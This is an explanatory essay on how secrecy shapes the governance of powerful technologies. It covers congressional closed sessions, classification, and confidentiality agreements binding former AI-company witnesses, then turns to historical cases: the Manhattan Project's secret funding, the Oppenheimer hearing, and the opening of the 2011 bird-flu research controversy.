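# Secrecy in the governance of frontier technology: classified briefings and the confidentiality of witnesses

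## How closed meetings work and what can bind a witness

Governments have often decided in secret what to do about a powerful new technology. During the Second World War, a few leaders of the US Congress directed money to the atomic bomb while nearly all their colleagues knew nothing about it. In 2011 and 2012, American officials and scientists debated in private whether journals should publish the details of experiments on bird flu. Since 2023, legislators have heard about artificial intelligence (AI) in private briefings, and in 2026 former employees of AI companies testified under oath. The usual argument for secrecy is that some details would help an enemy build a weapon or a rival copy a product. Secrecy also weakens accountability, because voters and most of their representatives cannot check a decision when they are not allowed to see the reasons for it.

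The two main restrictions on what a witness can say are government classification and private contracts. Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as harmful to national security if disclosed, and only people the government has cleared may receive it. A company can use a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids someone to reveal specified information, or a non-disparagement clause, which forbids someone to criticise the company even without revealing a secret. Congress's main tool against both restrictions is the subpoena, a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide for legislators and their staff from Congress's research arm, deals mostly with oversight of the executive branch, but its lessons generally apply to private companies too.

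### Private meetings, briefings and closed sessions

People use "closed-door meeting" for any meeting that the public and press may not attend. That covers events with very different legal consequences.

The least formal closed meeting is a private conversation, such as when a senator sees a chief executive in her office or a group of members invites researchers to dinner. The host decides who comes. Nobody takes an oath or has to write anything down, and afterwards the guests may describe the conversation to anyone unless they have promised not to. The federal law against false statements, section 1001 of the criminal code, has limited force here because it covers statements made to Congress about policy only when a committee or another office of Congress is conducting an authorised investigation or review.

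In a classified briefing, officials or companies give classified information to cleared legislators or staff, usually with no public record. Participants may not repeat what they heard to constituents, the press or colleagues who lack access. The material normally can't be published until the executive branch declassifies it. The two intelligence committees have a procedure for releasing it over the president's objection, which can end in a vote of the whole chamber, but this is an extreme step.

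A closed session is a formal committee hearing from which the committee excludes the public by rule or vote. Congress also calls it an "executive session", though the term is unrelated to the executive branch. The usual hearing procedures still apply: the chair can administer an oath, a stenographer or a recorder takes down the testimony, and the committee controls the transcript.

| | Informal private meeting | Classified briefing | Closed session |
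|---|---|---|---|
| Who attends | Anyone the host invites | Legislators, and staff with clearance | Committee members, authorised staff, the witness and usually counsel |
| Oath | None | Rare | At the chair's discretion |
| Record | None required | Usually none open to the public | Near-verbatim transcript in the House; transcript or recording in the Senate unless a majority votes to forgo it |
| Later publication | Participants may talk | After declassification, or in rare cases by vote of the chamber | By committee vote in the House; under each committee's own rules in the Senate |

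A committee can receive a classified briefing in a closed session. The House Armed Services and Intelligence Committees treat any classified information they receive as if they had received it in closed session, so the same limits on release apply. A whole chamber can also meet in closed session, though the House rarely does. The Congressional Research Service's *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate* (2014) lists four such House sessions since 1830, in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 2008.

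### Classification, clearance and secure rooms

The three levels of classification come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. Officials mark information Confidential if they could reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. A company's research is therefore not classified merely because it is dangerous, although the results of a government test of the company's product may well be. Data on nuclear weapons fall under a separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act. The order also forbids officials to classify something to hide a violation of law or spare an agency embarrassment, but outsiders have trouble enforcing this because they cannot see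 the document.

A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with information up to a given level. To see a particular piece of information, the person must also have a need-to-know, meaning that someone who already holds the information has determined that the person requires it for an official task. Conversations about the most sensitive intelligence must take place in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a secure room that the government has certified against eavesdropping. Participants must leave their phones outside and generally cannot take notes out of the room.

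Members of Congress have access to classified information by virtue of their office, without a clearance investigation, though House members must first sign an oath of secrecy. Their staff do need clearances, and a legislator whose technical adviser lacks one has to judge technical claims alone. Some committees try to reduce this problem. The House Armed Services Committee, for example, lets each member, with the chair's approval, bring personal staff with Top Secret clearances to hearings closed on national security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025).

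By statute, the president can in extraordinary circumstances limit notice of a covert action to eight congressional leaders, a group far smaller than a committee.

### How a committee closes a hearing

Hearings in both chambers of Congress are open by default, and a committee must vote to close one. The House has had such a rule since 1973, and in 1975 it limited how long a hearing could stay closed, according to the annotated text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*.

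Under House Rule XI, a committee can close a hearing by a record vote taken in open session with a majority of its members present. It must find that disclosing the testimony would endanger national security, compromise sensitive law enforcement information, or violate a law or a rule of the House. The vote covers that day, and the committee can use the same procedure to close one more. Four committees (Appropriations, Armed Services, Homeland Security and Intelligence) may add up to five further consecutive days.

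A separate provision protects reputations. If a committee member asserts that evidence may tend to defame, degrade or incriminate someone, or a witness says so about his or her own testimony, a majority of those present can close the hearing. The vote requires only a hearing quorum, which can be as few as two members. A former employee who plans to accuse a named manager of misconduct could therefore have to testify in a closed hearing even if no secret is involved.

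Senate Rule XXVI has a longer list. According to the text in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, a committee may close a meeting for:

- national defence secrets or confidential foreign relations
- the committee's own staffing and internal management
- accusations against an individual, or unwarranted invasions of privacy
- the identity of informers, or other secrets of law enforcement
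- trade secrets and certain commercial information, under conditions
- matters that other laws or government regulations keep confidential

Senate committees also follow slightly different steps. A senator moves to go into closed session, another seconds, and the committee may then meet in private only to discuss whether one of the six grounds applies. Immediately afterward, it holds a record vote in open session. One vote can close a series of meetings on the same subject for up to 14 calendar days.

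Trade secrets are the ground for closing a hearing that matters most to AI companies, but the Senate rule covers them in only two cases. In the first, an act of Congress requires government officers to keep the information confidential. In the second, the government obtained the information on a confidential basis, other than through the company's application for a specific government benefit, and secrecy is necessary to prevent undue injury to the company's competitive position. It is unclear how the rule applies to a witness who reveals a trade secret to the committee for the first time, since the government did not hold the information before she spoke. House Rule XI does not mention trade secrets, so a House committee that wanted to close a hearing to protect a company would have to argue that open testimony would violate a law, or find some other ground. Under the Australian Senate's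 *Procedural orders and resolutions of the Senate of continuing effect*, neither the chamber nor its committees entertain a claim of commercial confidentiality unless a minister makes it.

In the House, members who do not sit on the committee may attend a closed hearing as silent observers unless the full House votes to exclude them. They may also read the record of a closed session, but under a 1977 ruling by Speaker O'Neill they must do so in the committee's rooms, without copying it or taking personal notes. The Intelligence Committee is stricter and requires non-members to get its authorisation before they see the classified information it holds.

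The transcript of a closed House committee meeting stays secret until the committee votes, with a majority present, to release it. Witnesses have no automatic right to a copy of even their own closed testimony. The Homeland Security Committee's rules let its members and staff show such testimony to government personnel to obtain an official classification, so testimony can become classified after it is given. Senate committees must post a recording or transcript of an open meeting within 21 business days, but the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Rules Affecting Committees* (2018) confirms that closed meetings are exempt.

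### State secrecy and private confidentiality

The Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison for someone who wilfully passes information about the national defence to a person not entitled to receive it. Witnesses in open hearings are not exempt, because the public hears their testimony along with the legislators. People who receive clearances also sign agreements that the government can enforce separately from the criminal law. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take the profits of a former intelligence officer's book because he had published it without the review he had promised to undergo, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information.

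Congress and the executive branch partly disagree about how far classification binds a witness before Congress. Presidents have maintained that they control who receives classified information, but Congress has never accepted that they alone may decide what it sees. The Congressional Research Service's list of limits on congressional authority includes classified material, constitutional limits, common-law privileges, executive privilege and statutory limits on access, but has no heading for private contracts.

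Private parties enforce confidentiality mainly through civil lawsuits. Federal law defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue someone who discloses it without permission and seek damages or an injunction. Stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime, but the main offence requires an intent to benefit somebody other than the owner economically, which a witness testifying to a committee is unlikely to have. A non-disclosure agreement can cover much more than trade secrets, including everything a person learned at work. Someone who breaks it may lose money or shares, as under the exit contracts that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used until 2024.

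Congress shows little deference to trade secrets. The law firm Covington's *When Congress Seeks Cos. Nonpublic Info From Regulators* (2022) explains that agencies may not use the trade-secret exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, the law on public access to government records, to withhold information from Congress. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, must generally keep companies' proprietary information from the public but may give it to a committee with jurisdiction over the subject. These rules concern disclosure by regulators and do not settle whether a former employee may volunteer the same facts.

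### Why legislators have immunity and witnesses do not

The Speech or Debate Clause, in Article I of the Constitution, provides that senators and representatives "shall not be questioned in any other place" for any speech or debate in either chamber. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Speech or Debate Clause* (2012), this gives members immunity from prosecution and civil suits for their legislative acts. The clause is meant to keep presidents and courts from punishing legislators for their work. Courts have also applied it to committees. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), cited in an earlier Congressional Research Service report with the same main title, the Supreme Court ended a lawsuit that sought to stop a Senate committee's investigation.

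The best-known test of the Speech or Debate Clause with a classified document began on the night of June 29, 1971, when Senator Mike Gravel convened a subcommittee on public buildings, read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and placed all 47 volumes in the public record. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted these events in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) and held that the clause protected Gravel for what he did at the hearing. It also protected the aide who helped him, because modern legislators cannot do their work without aides. It did not protect the arrangements for a private press to publish the papers. The senator's immunity did not extend to Daniel Ellsberg, who had copied the study and given it to newspapers. The government prosecuted Ellsberg, and a judge dismissed the case in 1973 only because of government misconduct.

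Witnesses are closer to Ellsberg's position than to Gravel's. The Speech or Debate Clause names senators and representatives, and courts extended it to aides because aides carry out a member's own legislative acts, whereas a witness only supplies material for them. The tobacco company Brown & Williamson encountered both the clause's protection and its limits in the 1990s, after a former paralegal at one of its law firms had copied internal documents that later reached Congress. A Kentucky court ordered the paralegal not to disclose them. But when the company subpoenaed two congressmen to get the documents back, a federal appeals court ruled against it in 1995, citing the clause.

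The common law generally protects witnesses from defamation suits over relevant testimony in a legislative proceeding. It is much less certain whether a similar immunity defeats a claim for breach of contract.

### An example: the engineer with a non-disclosure agreement

Suppose an engineer has left an AI company. She knows the details of a training method, which is a trade secret, and she knows that managers released a model after it failed a safety test. None of this is classified, but she has signed a non-disclosure agreement covering everything she learned at work, along with a non-disparagement clause.

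**(a) A committee invites her to testify in public.** She may decline. If she accepts, her legal position is weaker than if she had been compelled to testify. Both chambers normally announce hearings at least a week ahead. House committees post a witness's written statement 24 hours before the hearing where practicable, so the company may learn what she plans to say in time to ask a court for an injunction. Judges are reluctant to forbid speech in advance, but they are less reluctant when the speaker has promised to keep quiet.

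If she describes the training method, the company has a strong claim against her for breach of contract and probably for misuse of a trade secret. The outcome is less clear if she describes the failed safety test. The agreement covers it, but she could invoke a statute that protects certain disclosures, or argue that public policy forbids a company to buy silence about a danger. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), a federal appeals court refused to let a drug company enforce settlement terms that kept employees from communicating with the agency that polices job discrimination. That agency was investigating violations of a particular law, whereas a committee may be considering a bill, and the Supreme Court has not decided how far the same reasoning applies to a committee. California, where several leading AI companies are based, has a statutory privilege for statements in legislative proceedings,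 but its courts have allowed some claims for breach of confidentiality agreements to proceed despite the parallel privilege for court proceedings.

The contract cannot stop the witness from discussing public information or her general expertise, or stop the committee from using whatever she says. If she calls the managers reckless, the non-disparagement clause becomes relevant, though it is again uncertain whether public policy would prevent its enforcement.

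**(b) The committee subpoenas her.** She now has a legal duty to appear. Garvey (2021), a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, told a House subcommittee that the recipient of a valid subpoena must comply unless a valid and overriding privilege or another legal justification permits otherwise. A non-disclosure agreement is a promise between two private parties, so it does not give her such a privilege.

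Many such agreements allow disclosure that the law requires, often on condition that the employee notifies the company first, which her lawyer would do. The company could then ask the committee to narrow its questions or hear her in private. The Speech or Debate Clause means it could not realistically sue the committee, but it might try suing her to keep her from complying. There is some precedent for this in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), where the Supreme Court heard the president's suit to keep his accountants from obeying House subpoenas. But that case depended on the separation of powers, and a company with only a contract would start from a much weaker position. Arnold & Porter's *Congressional Witnesses Must Appear to Invoke the Fifth* (2026), a law firm's note on a recent ruling, advises that courts are generally unlikely to interfere with an investigation that has a legitimate legislative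 purpose, and that a witness must ordinarily raise privileges within the congressional process rather than by staying away.

At the hearing, a member asks about the safety test. The witness can state that her contract forbids an answer. If the chair overrules the objection and directs her to respond, refusing exposes her to contempt of Congress, which the Congressional Research Service describes as Congress's means of responding to acts that obstruct the legislative process. Wilfully refusing to answer a pertinent question is a misdemeanour carrying one to twelve months in jail. Congress can also ask a court to order compliance or, in theory, detain the witness on its own authority, which it has not done since the 1930s. Since a contract cannot lawfully oblige someone to commit a crime, the company should not be able to recover damages for a truthful answer to a pertinent question. This is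 probably the most certain legal point in the example, though few courts have ruled on it in exactly these circumstances. The likely protection from damages explains why willing witnesses sometimes ask a committee for a "friendly" subpoena.

The witness is protected only for what she is compelled to disclose. If she describes the training method when asked about the safety test, talks to committee staff before the subpoena arrives, or repeats her answers to a reporter afterwards, the contract may bind her. If she kept company files without permission, a later order to produce them does not excuse her for taking them.

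**(c) The committee hears her in closed session.** The committee first needs a ground for closing the hearing, and under the current chamber rules her non-disclosure agreement is not enough. A senator could cite the trade-secret provision. A House committee might find the reputational ground easier to use if she plans to accuse named people.

Closing a meeting does not change a witness's confidentiality agreement with a company. If she testifies without a subpoena, she is still voluntarily disclosing the company's information to outsiders, though the company would struggle to prove much damage if the information stays within the committee. With a subpoena, she has the same protection as in a public hearing. Closure gives the company a practical safeguard only for as long as the committee agrees, because members can later vote to release the transcript and the company has little prospect of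 suing them for it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Protecting Sensitive Data During Congressional Inquiries* warns private clients that attention from Congress makes sensitive information more likely to become public.

Most of this would no longer hold if the safety test had been the government's own and officials had classified the results. A subpoena to a public hearing would not make it lawful for her to reveal them there. She would need a closed session in a secure room where everyone present was authorized to hear them, and the executive branch might still claim the right to decide whether she could speak.

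## The atomic bomb and the secret briefing of Congress, 1944 to 1954

In 1942 the US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project, the programme to build an atomic bomb. Congress had no intelligence committees then and no settled procedure for hearing about a secret weapon. The officials who ran the project decided for themselves how much to tell the legislators who funded it, and for more than a year they told Congress almost nothing.

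### Money without an explanation

At the end of 1942 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the government's wartime research, wrote to President Roosevelt that making a bomb would cost about $400 million, of which $315 million was new money. He wanted Roosevelt to ask Congress for a fund that the president could spend at his discretion. Bush wrote that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". The historian Alex Wellerstein, who quotes the letter in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011), adds that Bush also doubted that any appropriations committee would accept that the bomb was more than science fiction.

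Fear of German spies was a reason to keep the bomb secret from the public, and arguably from a leaky Congress. Concern that Congress might refuse to fund it was a different kind of reason, because an appropriations committee's job includes refusing money. Wellerstein thinks Bush probably judged the committee correctly, because the bomb was a very large gamble for a country at war.

Roosevelt gave his approval on December 28, 1942, the date in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Department of Energy, in its own history, puts the sum he approved at $500 million. Whichever starting figure one uses, the estimate was far too low: the government had spent around $2.2 billion by July 1945, according to Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*

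The Army could hide sums of this size because Congress voted wartime military money in huge lumps with few separate lines. *Manhattan district* (1945), a memo from Under Secretary Robert Patterson to the secretary of war, lists the two sources as money for the Corps of Engineers, the Army's construction branch, and "Expediting Production", a fund that Patterson himself supervised. A member who voted for either could not tell how much would go to the secret plants in Tennessee and Washington State. When the Army needed more, Patterson and General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, spoke to a House appropriations subcommittee in closed session and off the record. They said that a secret project explained the large request, and described it only in general terms.

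### The two briefings of 1944

By early 1944 the project needed too much money to rely on vague hints to Congress. On February 18 Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Marshall and Bush met with House Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin. They told the three men that the Army was building an atomic bomb, and explained what it would cost and why they thought Germany might be trying to build one too. The House leaders agreed to help get the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for.

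On June 10 Stimson and Bush gave the same account to four senators: Alben Barkley and Wallace White, who led the two parties in the Senate, and Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, who handled the Army's budget. Marshall was in Europe, where the Normandy landings had begun four days earlier. Congress authorised $800 million for the project that year, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

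These were effectively classified briefings, though they were not called that. The legislators came from both parties, which gave the arrangement some legitimacy, but they had no technical staff with them and no independent scientist to consult. Refusing would have meant overruling the secretary of war and the chief of staff on a subject most of the legislators had only just heard of.

The two meetings account for seven legislators, while Statecraft counts eight. In the popular version, which Scientific American repeats in a quotation, only one or two senators agreed to a blank cheque. In January 2024, a New York Times article presented the episode to a wide audience as a new discovery. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024), the Stanford historian Barton Bernstein objected that most of it had been known for decades and that the reporter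 had made several errors.

### How officials handled members who asked

The best-known questioner was Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee investigating waste in war production. In June 1943 Stimson told him by telephone that a plant near Pasco, Washington, was part of a very important secret development, and Truman agreed to drop the matter. A month later Truman wrote to an acquaintance in Washington State that the plant would make material for a "terrific explosion". Wellerstein suggests this leak may have justified the fear of telling Congress. Truman's committee later decided to visit Pasco anyway, but the War Department refused to let it in. Truman did not get a full briefing until late April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president.

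Patterson's memo, dated February 25, 1945, is more revealing about ordinary members. By then about 120,000 people were working at the project's sites. Constituents were passing on rumours of waste and expensive housing, and members were growing impatient because they could learn nothing officially. Two weeks before the memo, Patterson had asked another House subcommittee for permission to move more money into "Expediting Production". He told its members that the project was most secret, that the president had ordered it and that it mattered greatly for winning the war. When asked about the cost so far, he said it was about $1.2 billion. He declined to answer several other questions, and nobody objected to the transfer.

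Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan who sat on the subcommittee for the Army's budget, was harder to satisfy. Patterson had talked him out of an inspection visit a year earlier. On February 24, Patterson and General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, met Engel and two other Republicans, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth, in Taber's office. Patterson opened by scolding Engel for dictating a letter about the project to a stenographer. He said he did not know the nature of the work himself, but that Bush and other eminent people supported it and capable industrial companies were doing it. Engel replied that he had a duty to find out what the department was buying, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

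Taber and Wigglesworth, whom Patterson found friendly, proposed showing Engel a rough breakdown of what the Army had spent on land, roads, housing and industrial plant. Patterson recommended this to Stimson because he thought it would satisfy Engel "for the time being". The subcommittee's report was due for debate in the House within days. Patterson also proposed that the congressional leaders pick two senators and two representatives of "outstanding discretion and reliability" to tour the main sites. In the end, five members of the House Appropriations Committee, including Engel and Taber, visited the Tennessee plant in May 1945.

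The breakdown would have let Engel check whether the Army was overpaying for houses, but not ask whether the bomb was worth $2 billion or what the government meant to do with it. Some officials saw the political danger in such limited scrutiny. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that if the project failed, it would face relentless investigation and criticism.

The secrecy worked better against Germany, which never learned the extent of the project, than against the Soviet Union. Inside the United States, security officers dealt with more than 1,500 disclosures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Most of the cases they investigated resulted from carelessness or ignorance, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. The serious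 breach came from Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the bomb's design at Los Alamos. As a result, by the summer of 1945 Soviet intelligence knew far more about the bomb than nearly every member of Congress.

The journalist and historian Garry Wills has argued that the Manhattan Project's secret funding became a model for later covert government. FAS's *Bomb Power* (2010), a review of his book, finds the thesis not always clear or consistent. It is easier to show that the funding set a precedent than that it caused later secrecy. The Army covered its dealings with legislators in one chapter of a secret in-house history that now runs to 13,904 digitised pages. The contents list of The Black Vault's *Manhattan District History* places the chapter in a volume called "Auxiliary Activities".

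### The Smyth Report

Total secrecy ended when the first bomb fell on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. Thousands of scientists knew parts of the story, and reporters would soon ask them about it. Groves had prepared for this by having Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the project, write an account for publication. Stimson went over the draft with Groves and two aides on August 1, according to his diary entry, posted by JF Ptak Science Books (2008). Stimson would have preferred to publish nothing, but Groves had persuaded him that a careful official account was a lesser evil than whatever independent scientists might say without one.

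The government released the report on August 12, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to Groves, had drawn up rules for what it could include. Broadly, a fact had to help readers understand the project or be useful to science. It also had to either have no real bearing on making bombs or be something that competent scientists already knew, could work out or could discover quickly with modest means. The report therefore covers nuclear physics at length and leaves out most of the engineering, including implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium used in the Nagasaki bomb.

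In his foreword to Smyth (1945), Groves wrote that the report contained all the scientific information the government could release without harming national security. He told readers not to ask project staff for more, and warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without permission risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act. Scientists could therefore use the report to judge what they could safely discuss.

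*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* had real merit as a way of informing the public. Smyth wrote it for scientists and engineers who could explain atomic bombs to their fellow citizens, and he admitted in the preface that secrecy had affected both the details and the general emphasis. Secrecy had also damaged the historical record he was working from. Smyth noted that wartime documents often omitted the importance of plutonium and sometimes did not mention the bomb at all. The separation of public from secret information was also imperfect. A remark about fission products "poisoning" the plutonium reactors slipped into the first printing but was missing from the Princeton University Press edition a few weeks later, so anyone who compared the two could see that the remark mattered.

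### Restricted Data

Congress put a permanent system in place with the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946. The act moved the programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a new legal category, Restricted Data. This meant all data concerning:

- the manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs)
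- the use of fissionable material to produce power

The only exception was for data that the commission decided it could publish without harming the common defence and security.

Ordinary information stays unclassified until an official decides otherwise. Congress reversed this default for atomic energy. An idea that falls under one of the three headings is secret from the moment somebody has it until an official releases it, so people often call such information "born secret". On a literal reading, a physicist with no government contract who works out a bomb design on her own has created Restricted Data and may not show it to a colleague. The 1946 act allowed the death penalty for disclosure with intent to injure the United States.

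This system has the advantage that the law applies to a dangerous idea before any official notices it. But private people can't easily know when they are breaking the law, and the courts have never settled whether the government may constitutionally restrict ideas it had no part in creating. They came close in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information. The House Committee on Government Operations (1980) later examined Restricted Data together with secrecy orders on inventions and government interest in academic cryptography.

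Congress also passed the act without knowing about a wartime agreement with Britain. At Quebec in August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that neither country would use the bomb without the other's consent, and that the two would share their work. The 1946 act cut Britain off from American atomic information. The leading members of Congress on atomic matters learned of the agreement in May 1947 and were angry, especially about the British veto. Senator Brien McMahon, the act's main author, later told Churchill that he would not have written it as he did had he known. This is perhaps the easiest harm of wartime secrecy to demonstrate, because the secrecy changed what Congress enacted.

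### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress used the 1946 act to set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, to avoid repeating the wartime arrangement. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a duty that Congress extended to the Defense Department in 1954. Unlike most joint committees, it could send bills to both chambers. It had its own cleared staff and did much of its work in closed session.

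The main argument that this was strong oversight is that the committee knew its subject. Its members served for years, learned the field and could question officials about things that no other legislators were allowed to hear. The best example comes from late 1960, when members toured bases in Europe where allied forces kept American nuclear weapons. They found that sometimes little more than a lone American sentry protected a bomb from unauthorised use. Their secret report reached President Kennedy early in 1961 and helped persuade him to have electronic locks put on the weapons. A public hearing would almost certainly have revealed the problem before it could be fixed.

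Critics answer that the committee became an advocate for the programme it was supposed to supervise. Much of their evidence comes from the debate over the hydrogen bomb. In the autumn of 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash effort to build one, and most of the commissioners agreed. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the commission from 1947 to 1952, describes how McMahon, by then the committee's chairman, pressed Truman to go ahead. Truman went ahead in January 1950. The next year McMahon called for the country to spend several times as much on atomic weapons.

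The public might have missed this debate without a committee member's slip. On November 1, 1949, while arguing for tighter secrecy on a television programme, Senator Edwin Johnson mentioned that American scientists were working on a far more powerful bomb.

The hydrogen bomb decision does not fully support either side of this argument. The committee helped overrule the agency it oversaw, so it plainly was not deferential. But it pushed for more and bigger weapons, and legislators who might have pushed the other way lacked the information to do so. The committee's structure made this worse. A bill ordinarily passes through separate House and Senate committees, and each can catch what the other missed. Here the same eighteen people handled legislation for both chambers, and their colleagues had to take the classified part of the argument on trust.

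Secrecy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Congress dismantled the Joint Committee in 1977, and Garamendi (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, makes much the same complaint about its successors in *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb*. He argues that the structures of Congress amplify hawkish voices, that members defer to a "nuclear priesthood" of military strategists, and that spending only goes up. He also faults Congress for holding no public hearings on the Sentinel missile, which is badly late and over budget. The overrun is public knowledge, so classification alone can't explain the lack of hearings. Garamendi is a critic of nuclear spending and is making a case, but the pattern persisted after 1977, which suggests that a small closed committee intensified a bias Congress would have had anyway.

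### The Oppenheimer hearing

Access to secret files also gave the Joint Committee's staff unusual power over individuals. William Borden, its executive director until 1953, had studied Oppenheimer's security file and come to distrust his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. In November 1953, after leaving the committee, he wrote to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance the following month and offered him a hearing.

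Much of the evidence against Oppenheimer was old. He had given money to Communist-supported causes in the 1930s, and several of his friends and relatives had been party members. In June 1943 an Army investigator, Boris Pash, reported that he might still have party connections. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance the next month anyway because he considered him "absolutely essential to the project", according to the National Counterintelligence Center. By 1954 the atomic bomb had been built, and Oppenheimer had made enemies over the hydrogen bomb.

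The hearing ran from April 12 to May 6, 1954, before a three-man board chaired by Gordon Gray, a university president and former secretary of the Army. It was an administrative proceeding inside the commission, so neither the rules of Congress nor those of a criminal court applied. According to the transcript, Gray said on the first day that the commission regarded the proceedings and the record as strictly confidential between its officials, Oppenheimer, his lawyers and the witnesses, and that it would not "take the initiative" in releasing anything. He gave similar assurances to the witnesses who followed. About forty people testified, including Oppenheimer.

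The defence worked under several handicaps:

- **The file.** The board spent a week before the hearing reading the investigative file with the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, asked to take part and Gray's board refused. He never saw the file.
- **Clearance.** Robb received an emergency clearance in about a week. Garrison at first decided not to apply, because the commission would not clear his colleagues as well. When he changed his mind, his clearance did not come through before the hearing ended, and he had to leave the room whenever the testimony turned to classified matters.
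- **Surprise.** Robb questioned Oppenheimer about conversations from 1943 that Army officers had secretly recorded, and only afterwards did the defence get to see the transcripts. When Robb asked why he had told a security officer a false story, Oppenheimer answered, "Because I was an idiot."
- **Wiretaps.** The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's telephone calls, including some with his lawyers, and sent reports to Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman.

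The board concluded by two votes to one that Oppenheimer was loyal but should not get his clearance back. On June 29 the commissioners upheld the result by four to one. Henry Smyth, who wrote the 1945 report, dissented.

By then the testimony was no longer confidential. Garrison had given the charges and Oppenheimer's written reply to the *New York Times*, which printed them on the hearing's second day. In June he released the board's findings. Strauss wanted the public to see the testimony, which he thought would justify the commission. He got his chance when another commissioner, Eugene Zuckert, lost a summary of it on a train. The summary was soon found, but the commission still decided to publish the testimony, on the grounds that the contents might leak anyway. In mid-June, about six weeks after the hearing ended, the Government Printing Office published the 992-page transcript, with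 some classified passages removed.

Edward Teller, the physicist who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, suffered most of all the witnesses. He had testified that he wanted the country's vital interests in hands "which I understand better, and therefore trust more". When colleagues read this in print, some refused to shake his hand. Gray had been sincere as far as anyone can tell, but the commission owned the transcript and could change its mind, and the witnesses had no contract or statute to enforce his assurance.

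Publication backfired on Strauss. Many readers found the procedure unfair, and the transcript became the main evidence against the commission that had released it. The Department of Energy, the commission's successor, restored the deleted passages in 2014. Historians who read them found little that still looked dangerous to reveal, and found some testimony favourable to Oppenheimer. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision because the commission had broken its own rules in reaching it.

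## The bird flu papers and a classified briefing that preceded a reversal, 2011 to 2012

Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data, the "born secret" category for atomic energy. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the results of basic research funded by the US government stay open unless the government classifies them. Officials had not classified the alarming bird flu experiments that two laboratories finished in 2011, so they could only ask the scientists and journals to leave out the details, which they did on the advice of an expert board. Four months after its first vote, the board reversed itself at a closed meeting that included a classified briefing.

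### Two experiments with ferrets

H5N1 is a flu virus that mostly infects birds. It had caused 576 known human cases and 339 deaths since 2003, according to *Biological Security* (2012), the transcript of a hearing held that April by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The true death rate may be lower, since doctors are more likely to miss mild cases. The virus had not caused a pandemic because it did not spread easily from person to person.

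Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin wanted to know whether the H5N1 bird flu virus could become able to spread through the air among mammals, which nobody knew at the time. Their groups worked separately, both with money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Each group produced an altered virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which scientists use in flu research because the disease affects them in some of the ways it affects people.

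The finding could help health officials watch wild strains for similar changes and prepare vaccines. But the papers explained how the researchers had made the viruses, and a hostile government, a terrorist or a careless scientist might try to repeat the work. Research with this potential for both benefit and harm is called "dual-use". Thomas Inglesby, a physician who ran a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, told the Senate hearing that a strain a hundred times less lethal than natural H5N1 would still put millions of lives at risk if it spread like seasonal flu.

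Fouchier's paper was more worrying than Kawaoka's because Fouchier had started from the wild H5N1 virus, whereas Kawaoka had worked with a hybrid of H5N1 and a milder flu virus. This explains much of the later difference between the votes on the two papers.

### The first recommendation

In October 2011 the government gave both manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts created after the terrorist attacks of 2001. The board had about two dozen members, including microbiologists, public health specialists and lawyers. NIH, which had paid for the experiments, also provided the board's staff.

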